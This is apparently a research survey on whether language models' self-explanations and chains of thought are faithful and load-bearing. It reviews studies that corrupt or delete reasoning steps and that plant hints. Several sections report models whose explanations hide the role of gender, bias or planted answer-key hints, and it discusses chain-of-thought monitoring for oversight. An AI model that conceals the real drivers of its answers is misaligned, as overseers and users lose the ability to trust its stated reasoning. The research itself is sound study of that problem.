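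Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Walk the Talk?* that explanations can hide the role of gender. They asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

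Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness without an observer. They have a second model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and rewrite the question with one concept changed. Two numbers then describe each concept:

- its effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes (they use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions)
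- its implied effect, which is how often the model's explanations treat the concept as having mattered

Faithfulness is the correlation between these numbers across the concepts in a question. In the nursing example, gender has a large effect but an implied effect of zero, which lowers the correlation. The score doesn't depend on a predictor, but it ignores the direction of an effect, so an explanation that lists age as a reason against a candidate scores just as well if age actually counted in the candidate's favour. Changing one concept at a time can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

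On questions about social bias, Matton and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes hid the influence of bias and of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers.

However, hidden bias does not seem to explain most of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not noticeably raise the risk of a highly misleading explanation, but changing their education did. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the risk by a factor of 1.8. Models probably have trouble describing how they weigh some of the features most relevant to the task.

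Some predictions fail because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, not because of a fault in the explanation. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated that an ideal predictor, which always predicted the model's most likely answer, would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

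### Open-ended answers

A reader can predict a yes-or-no answer exactly, but not the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether an explanation lets a reader predict what the output will contain. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of a story about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony.

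In one study, GPT-4 Turbo explained its news summaries and its replies to people seeking medical advice. The model then split each explanation into small units, such as "key event" or "persistent nasal discharge", and wrote new articles or patients' questions to which the explanation should also apply. Human annotators checked which of the expected units appeared in the model's responses to these new inputs.

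| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc explanation | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Explanations split correctly into units | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the explanation fully applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Summarising is a skill that works much the same way on any article, whereas medical advice draws on facts the model learned in training, and a small detail can change the advice. They give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise. If that person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice changes from warming up properly to stopping the supplement.

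The distinction is reasonable, but two tasks are not enough to establish it, especially when their prompts differed. Limpijankit and colleagues told the models to keep their news explanations abstract and warned of a heavy penalty for any detail of the story, but asked for specific symptoms, causes and recommendations in the medical explanations. Nearly every news summary includes the key event, whether or not a model has explained that it should. The researchers did not measure how many units a reader could have predicted without the explanation, so the high precision for news may largely reflect how general the explanations were.

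The poor splitting of medical explanations is another problem. If GPT-4 Turbo misses a symptom, it can invent a new patient without that symptom, and different advice would then be consistent with the original explanation. As a check, the researchers gave the model the original explanation when it wrote its new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They concluded that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour. But the check shows only that the model can repeat recommendations it has been given, not that they suited the new patient.

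When the researchers repeated the test with three models and GPT-4 Turbo as annotator, news usually scored higher. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose post-hoc explanations had a precision of 0.66 on both tasks. Results from other tests also fit poorly with the distinction between skill and knowledge. Diagnosing diabetes depends on medical knowledge, yet it had the highest gain of any dataset in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that few counterfactual edits to school mathematics problems passed their check, although school mathematics is largely a skill. Whether an answer depends on a few features that the explanation can name may matter more than whether the task calls for skill or knowledge.

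*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on behaviour from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They also gave it the output of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved its predictions.

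These descriptions are not self-explanations, but they failed for a relevant reason. To be useful for prediction, an explanation has to connect the edited feature to the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both, but those from one tool stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on such experiments, which made the models better at predicting the effect of an edit, even in unfamiliar settings. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Cheah and colleagues had found a similar gap between yes-or-no reports and prose.

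### How much of the spread belongs to the task

Averaged over all 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, the explanations of every Gemma 3 model and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Several things besides the usefulness of the explanations affect the score, so the roughly sevenfold difference between the two averages may not mean that explanations are seven times as useful for diabetes as for the dilemmas.

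**Counterfactuals.** Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the task fixed and varied the follow-up questions. They tested older models on the same kind of factual yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues used. In one part of the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of follow-up question, first without its explanations and then with them. The last column of the table applies Mayne and colleagues' formula to Hong and Roth's results.

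| Follow-up question | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | 25% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | 17% |
| Changes a quantity ("some birds" for "all birds") | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Changes an assumption (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0% |
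| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −5% |

The range is 30 points on a single task, compared with 37 points between the datasets of Mayne and colleagues. With only 100 questions of each kind, much of this could be chance, but the results show that a difference this large can occur within one task. The participants' written reasons suggest why the choice of question matters. People did well when the follow-up question concerned a criterion stated in the explanation, and had to guess when it changed a condition that was not mentioned there.

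Mayne and colleagues also found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the counterfactuals differed from the original in more features. The moral dilemmas, which had the lowest score, were the only dataset for which they had to build the pairs differently, by keeping the same kinds of character and changing how many there were.

How much explanations improve predictions depends on the predictor. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of a weak model judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The human participants gained only 2 points, though their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Predictors still differ after normalising. In Mayne and colleagues' data, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised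 gain of 23%. Today's stronger models would probably need the explanations even less. The choice of predictor affects comparisons between studies more than comparisons between the seven datasets, which all had the same five predictors.

In the baseline, predictors normally see the model's original answer but not its explanation. When Mayne and colleagues withheld the answer too, Qwen 3 0.6B went from the lowest gain over the baseline in its family to the highest. This model gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so predictors can learn a lot from its original answer alone. The choice of baseline could also change a ranking of tasks, wherever a model favours one answer.

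**An honest explanation may not help prediction.** In some dilemmas, the model must choose between two groups of equal size. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the prompt required a choice. That explanation may be completely honest, but it gives no basis for predicting what the model will choose, so a low gain on such questions is partly due to the questions themselves.

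Even so, explanations are probably less faithful on ethical and social questions. Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social stereotypes, using counterfactuals written by a language model. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. They also note that Matton and colleagues, who used neither predictors nor a baseline, found explanations less faithful on ethical issues. The two methods differ so much that it is hard to attribute their agreement to any one choice of counterfactuals or predictor. The rest of the ranking has no comparable support, and neither does the sevenfold difference between diabetes and the dilemmas.

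## When the written reasoning drives the answer

In a prediction test, a chain of thought is information for an observer, like any other explanation. But a chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can also use it. Written reasoning is load-bearing if its content constrains the answer, so that corrupting a step can change the answer. Suppose a model writes "he is under 50" about the heart patient, and an experimenter changes this to "he is over 70" before the model answers. If the answer switches from no to yes, the sentence was load-bearing. If the answer stays the same, the model either took the man's age from the original description or did not use it.

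Reasoning can be load-bearing without being faithful. It is load-bearing if the answer depends on the written text, and faithful to the extent that the text reflects the computation behind the answer. A model might solve an easy sum internally and write out the same steps accurately without using them, in which case the text is faithful but not load-bearing. It might also lean towards "no" because of the patient's job, write an argument about his age that leads to "no", and then rely on that argument. The argument is load-bearing, because corrupting it would change the answer, but it isn't fully faithful, because it never mentions the job.

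### Corrupting a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether small models rely on their written steps. They used three collections of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles such as tracking objects as people swap them). The test works like this:

1. The model answers a question correctly in at least three steps. In one step, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8.
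2. The experimenters corrupt the step, so that she buys 7 more and has 12.
3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model continues from the corrupted step until it reaches an answer.

If the model answers 8 without comment, it has silently bypassed the error. If it points out that the problem says 3 and not 7, it has corrected itself. If it answers 12, the error has propagated. The model has to continue the same text because a new request for the answer would let it solve the problem from scratch. The question is still in its context, though, so the right number is always available.

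On GSM8K, the experimenters changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two collections, they inserted misleading text, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. The table shows how often the error propagated, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
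| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma, errors propagated more often on the collections that were harder for it. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from being "decorative" to affecting the answer as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. Corrupting an early step in the reasoning also did more damage than corrupting a late one, partly because an early error has more steps left to affect.

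The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked 35 of Gemma's continuations that the scoring had marked as propagated errors and found that 40% had reached the right answer. The scoring had trouble with answers that were words or option letters. If that proportion is typical, the true rate is about 25%, not far above the rate for MMLU. In a small random sample, they counted propagated errors in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, 15% of the MMLU ones and none from GSM8K. The order of the three collections therefore seems right, but the size of the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is uncertain.

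The split between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A model judge classified the correct continuations, and the share it labeled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

### Difficulty and the type of corruption

GSM8K was the easiest collection for Gemma and the only one with corrupted numbers, so its low rate might mean only that changed numbers are easy to ignore. Jia and Mu checked this by trying both types of corruption on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a part of BIG-Bench Hard made up of long sums.

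| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both types propagated more often on the harder task. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. In the long sums, adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as more than doubling it.

Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. They attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. But the table shows that on the long sums, a changed number misled Gemma more than three times as often as misleading text did. This difference has little effect on the regression because only 939 of the continuations had changed numbers in long sums. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does whether the corruption affects something the rest of the calculation uses.

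The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same four-option format and the same types of corruption. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of questions right, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where it got 36% right.

Lucky guesses may account for part of this. Random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right, so many of Gemma's correct answers in college mathematics were probably luck. A model that has guessed has no firm answer to return to, so almost any disturbance might change its choice. Jia and Mu did find that continuations with propagated errors reused more of the words introduced by the corruption than bypasses did, but on MMLU the shares were only 3.8% and 1.9%. Rewording a step without changing its meaning, then counting the changed answers, would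 show how much of the effect is due to unstable guesses.

Llama showed much the same pattern. When the experimenters changed numbers, errors propagated in about 12% of cases on GSM8K and 78% on the long sums. On all three collections, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and was misled by the corruption more often, as one would expect if the effect depends on how hard the task is for the particular model.

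The DeepSeek model, which learned from reasoning text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, fits less well. Its errors also propagated more often on the collections where it was less accurate, but the rates were all low. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard it was less accurate than Llama, yet its errors propagated much less often. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning led it to check its steps routinely. But they corrupted only the numbered steps, which this model writes after a long passage of thinking, when it may already have worked out the answer. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the answer depended on the thinking itself.

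All three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu tested none above 70 billion. School mathematics that challenges Llama-3.1-8B is trivial for the leading models of 2026. The percentages won't hold for those models, but the link with relative difficulty might.

### Why some tasks need written steps

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. When a problem needs more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, in (7 × −4 + 9) × (−6 − 8 × 3), the brackets come to −19 and −30, so the answer is 570. If someone changes the written −19 to −12, a model that relies on the text will answer 360. A model can add 5 and 3 apples without writing anything down, so its answer doesn't have to depend on a written total.

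Other answers don't depend on any one step because there are several ways to reach them, as with a film review full of complaints.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought often bring little or no gain in accuracy outside mathematics and symbolic problems. Neither result shows how the written reasoning affects the answer to a commonsense question, since a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate.

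Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested this with questions on commonsense, law-school analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. They measured the probability of the model's final answer before any reasoning and again after each step. If that probability stays flat, it suggests that the model had settled on its answer before writing anything, but doesn't prove it, because the model might have considered other options and returned to its first choice.

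Conventional chat models changed their initial answer in only 25% of cases, and their lines were flat on most tasks. The lines moved more on the graduate science questions, which fits the pattern in Jia and Mu's results. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases. That finding and the small DeepSeek model's resistance to corrupted steps seem to conflict, but both could be right if the thinking passage determines the answer and the numbered steps only present the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the thinking passage, which Jia and Mu left unchanged.

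The kind of training mattered as much as the task. Two models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, changed their answer in 24% of cases, about as rarely as the chat models. When they did change it, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake.

The boundary between easy and hard tasks is also moving, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps.

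### Influence that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning that affects a model's answer can still omit the main reason for it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, as Afolabi and colleagues did with medical exams. They select the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that models followed planted cues that their chains of thought never mentioned. Young reports that *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

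Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

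| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The key of an automated grader | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 75% of cases, almost twice the rate in the 2025 study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints.

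Users who see only the final response learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the hint came up in about 87% of the thinking passages but only 29% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short final response may leave out most of the thinking for ordinary reasons. The thinking passages are still useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring them for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

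It is less clear whether models disclose hints less often on harder questions. All 12 models were less accurate on GPQA than on MMLU, but the best available comparison is between models. The six models that were most accurate without hints acknowledged hints in 78% of cases on average, compared with 60% for the other six. The questions were harder for the second group, which is consistent with difficulty reducing disclosure, but the evidence is weak because the groups also differ in training. OLMo-3.1-32B, which is in the less accurate group, still acknowledged 81% of hints.

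On a harder task, the written reasoning may have more influence on the answer while being less open about how the model reached it. A model without a firm answer of its own is probably easier to sway with a hint, and it may then write steps that justify the hinted option. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into text. But for models without special training in reasoning, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful as any other output.

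Lewis-Lim and colleagues show that reasoning can drive an answer without disclosing what influenced it. On commonsense questions, the reasoning of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often led it towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. On graduate science questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned the hint, but the model had been confident of the hinted answer from the start. The reasoning was more open about the hint on the harder task, but the models also differed, and nobody has shown that difficulty explains the difference.

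### Deleting steps

Corrupting a step requires control over the text that the model continues, which companies often do not allow for their best models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler test on 16 models, including several leading ones of early 2026. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time, gave the model the rest and asked for the answer. They also gave it each sentence alone. This produces two measures, which they combine into a score:

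necessity = share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer

sufficiency = share of sentences that alone produce the original answer

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The table shows necessity for some of the models on two tasks.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
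| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning. No single ranking of tasks fits every model in the table, since necessity was higher on mathematics for some and on film reviews for others.

The main objection is that deleting a step from an accurate explanation can also leave the answer unchanged if the steps are redundant. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave five steps to explain why the review "very, very slow" is negative, including that slowness is a flaw and that the tone is critical. Deleting any one step leaves four that support the same answer, so the explanation could have a necessity of zero even if it accurately described how the model decided.

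Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own, then deleting a step disrupts at most one of the *k* routes, so necessity can be at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd for judging a film review. But the inequality sets a maximum for *k*, not a minimum, so their reply fails and the objection stands. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

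The prompt makes this problem worse. After each deletion, the model saw the original question again along with the remaining sentences. It could ignore the reasoning and answer from the review, so low necessity shows only that the model did not need the deleted sentence on a second attempt.

Some of the high scores are also doubtful. o4-mini reportedly changed its verdict on a film review after 88% of deletions, and a single sentence restored the original verdict in only 1.6% of cases. But the model could see the review each time and had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the original about half the time. Missing or misread answers could produce such figures. Basu and Chakraborty found such a problem with Claude, whose necessity score for sorting news by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% after they corrected the program that extracted its answers.

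They also conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes written steps matter. This conclusion is shaky too, because o4-mini is one of their main examples. It also fits poorly with GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as a product of reinforcement learning but whose necessity was only 0.3% on film reviews.

Their experiment with artificial tasks is more informative because they controlled how many clues each question contained. When a review had one decisive word, deleting a sentence of reasoning changed Claude's answer in 3% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2's in 8% and GPT-OSS-120B's in 18%. When the review had conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figures rose to 35%, 28% and 30%. On chains of sums, the figure was 43% for GPT-OSS-120B but only 7% for Claude, perhaps because Claude could redo the sums without the missing step. With conflicting clues, each sentence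 of reasoning may carry a consideration that no other sentence repeats, so deleting one from an honest explanation is more likely to change the answer.

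## Why free-form explanations are hard to measure

Basu and Chakraborty deleted parts of a model's reasoning, using sentences as the unit. A model can put two considerations in one sentence or spread one consideration over three sentences, which would change its necessity score even if its reasoning stayed the same.

Any rigorous measurement needs a fixed unit to count, a reference to compare the count with, a defined set of conditions, and similar results when repeated. For explanations, the conditions are the alternative inputs on which an experimenter checks the model's behaviour.

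A list of important words comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. The unit is the word, and the alternative input is the text with certain words removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the two standard scores, which in outline are:

comprehensiveness = share of inputs for which removing the *k* most important parts changes the answer

sufficiency = share of inputs for which keeping only those parts preserves the answer

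Some methods identify single words and others identify phrases, so removing the top three "parts" takes out more text for some methods than for others. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting *k*, the number of parts removed, until every method alters the same number of words. They can't do the same for free-form explanations, because a claim has no standard length.

### Counting claims

Take the invented explanation of the heart patient again:

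> He is under 50, and his cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. These facts outweigh the flat ST segment, so heart disease is unlikely.

Suppose that an experimenter changes the facts it mentions, leaves everything else alone, and gets these answers:

| Change to the patient | Does the model's "no" become "yes"? |
|---|---|
| Age over 60 | Yes |
| High cholesterol | Yes |
| High blood pressure | No |
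| High cholesterol and high blood pressure | Yes |
| All three changes at once | Yes |

A claim passes if changing what it mentions changes the answer. If we divide the explanation by clause, it makes three claims: that his age mattered, that his cholesterol and blood pressure mattered, and that together these facts outweighed the ST segment. All three pass, so the score is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. If we divide it by single facts, it makes four claims, because cholesterol and blood pressure become separate claims. The blood pressure claim fails, so the score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

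Both divisions are defensible. The first follows the grammar, and a doctor might well treat cholesterol and blood pressure as one point about general risk. The second shows which fact made no difference. If the pass mark is 80%, the explanation passes under the first division and fails under the second. Finer splitting doesn't always lower the score. If a joint claim passes only when every part matters, the division by clause gives 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

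Using a language model to divide up the text adds errors that may differ by task, as they did between news and medical advice in the study by Limpijankit and colleagues.

### Nothing to compare with

A measure of faithfulness should compare an explanation's claims with the process inside the model, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic's tracing of Claude's arithmetic came closest to doing so, but it captured only a fraction of the computation.

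Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using the correct answer to a question to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation should score equally well whether the model's answer is right or wrong. They also reject measuring faithfulness by how well people do when they use the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected what the model had relied on.

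Explanations written by people are no better as a reference, because people explain the same decision differently for good reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds and values may interpret, label and explain the same post differently. Scoring a model against one annotator's explanation would penalise it for agreeing with another. The researchers recommend accepting several valid explanations. This is sensible for judging plausibility but doesn't help with faithfulness, because none of the annotators knows how the model decided.

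### Which other inputs to consider

Most researchers therefore judge explanations by the model's behaviour instead, and their judgement depends on which other inputs they consider. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves this for sufficiency. Under the paper's general definition, an explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for how the model produced its output.

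The definition extends the one for lists of features. To test a list, hold the listed features fixed, let the rest of the input vary, and average the model's outputs. The list is sufficient if this average matches the output for the original input. Prose does not hold any particular feature fixed, so Nguyen and colleagues consider every input that could have received the same explanation. In words, the condition is:

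output for the original input = average output over the inputs that could have the same explanation

"Output" here means the probability of each possible answer. The average depends on how common each input is. Their theorem states that if the model's output varies among inputs with the same explanation, that explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

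Suppose a model explains its answer for every patient under 50 with the words "I went by the patient's age, which is under 50." In fact, it answers yes for these patients if their chest pain is typical of angina and no otherwise. The heart patient's pain is not typical, so the model answers no for him.

- In a screening programme where nobody under 50 has typical angina pain, everyone with this explanation gets a no. The average output is 100% "no", which matches his, so the explanation is sufficient.
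- In a cardiology clinic where 40% of the patients under 50 have such pain, the average is 60% "no" and 40% "yes". It doesn't match, so the explanation is insufficient.

Although the patient, the model and the explanation are the same in both places, we can't judge whether the explanation is sufficient without specifying where the patients come from.

For heart patients, an experimenter can draw the alternatives from hospital records. A free-form question about why Jordan stayed late at the office has no such records behind it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the model supply the alternatives, and call the resulting measure self-consistent sufficiency:

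1. The model answers the original input.
2. It explains the answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes other inputs that would fit it.
4. It answers each of these.
5. The experimenter compares the new outputs with the original one.

With this method, the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance what an explanation might leave out, as they would with a planted hint. Its results agreed with those of tests based on planted features where both applied. The drawback is that the model under test also writes the test. Two models never face quite the same questions, and a model that produced near-copies of the original input would score well however vague its explanation was. High scores would therefore be hard to interpret. But Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and low scores are more convincing because choosing the alternatives gives the models an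 advantage. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests of their time. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A researcher who accepts this can discredit an explanation method by finding two models that always make the same predictions but get different explanations from it. But the same language model can give a different answer or explanation when someone repeats the question. The assumption is doubtful even for perfectly repeatable models. Claude and a child who carries the 1 both add 36 and 59 to get 95, but they use quite different methods.

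Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical inputs with the same answer should then have similar explanations. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and adding "Please answer this question" can make the model less accurate, so inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model.

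Tests that remove words rely on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, because it can fall back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the text has words missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal had similarly argued in 2021 that texts with words removed differ from those a model normally encounters, so its reaction to them may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

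Better experiments can fix much of this. Repeated runs, which Mayne and colleagues used, show how much of a result is due to chance. Averaging over rewordings that keep the meaning would reduce the effect of details such as commas. Comparing real records, such as two heart patients from the same dataset, avoids mangled text. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if a model keeps its verdict after the words it named as decisive are removed, this can be evidence against the explanation.

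The assumption that features have independent effects is harder to drop. If a patient's age matters only when his cholesterol is normal, changing one feature at a time will not reveal the connection, so the experimenter has to change features in combination. A description with 18 features allows 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of features to keep or remove, and a passage of prose has no definite number of features.

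Herrewijnen and colleagues would give more weight to whether people can act on an explanation. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the problem of measuring faithfulness remains.

### Consistent or faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that even well-designed faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine its internal process. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate mechanisms that happen to agree. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

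A comparison of the existing tests covered 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. That range includes both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, but for chains of thought alone it was still 1% to 58%.

The results for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, show how this can happen. On the same task, its chains of thought scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others, because its answers hardly changed whatever the experimenter altered. An unchanged answer passes when the experimenter paraphrases the reasoning, but fails when the experimenter adds a mistake to it.

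Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, by blanking out various combinations of words, and does the same for the explanation. It then compares the two sets of contributions:

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the contributions to the answer and the contributions to the explanation

A CC-SHAP score of 1 means that the model used the parts of the input in the same proportions for its answer and its explanation. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated every test three times on one task, the results of the older tests varied widely because the models wrote a different explanation each time. CC-SHAP scores barely changed, because the input's contributions stayed almost the same when the wording of the explanation changed.

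Nguyen and colleagues object that measures of this kind, though stable, do not assess the text of the explanation. An explanation that called the flat ST segment reassuring would score the same as one that called it worrying if both drew on the same words of the input. The choice of formula also matters. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), a larger study of the same kind of consistency, found that comparing the ranking of the words gave a sharper and more stable signal than the cosine. Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that CC-SHAP escapes their own objection, and describe it as a measure of self-consistency that gets somewhat closer to the model's workings.

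They are right about what the tests observe, but how much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor who wonders what the model would have answered for a slightly older patient needs an explanation that agrees with the model's behaviour, and a behavioural test checks that directly. A developer who suspects the model has a hidden rule that applies only in rare cases can't rely on such a test, because the test's inputs may never trigger the rule.

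### When the measures disagree

The measures can be tested on explanations whose faithfulness is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by giving two copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy is given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, an explanation that she is a researcher should be faithful and an explanation that she is a lawyer should not. A measure's score is the share of such pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

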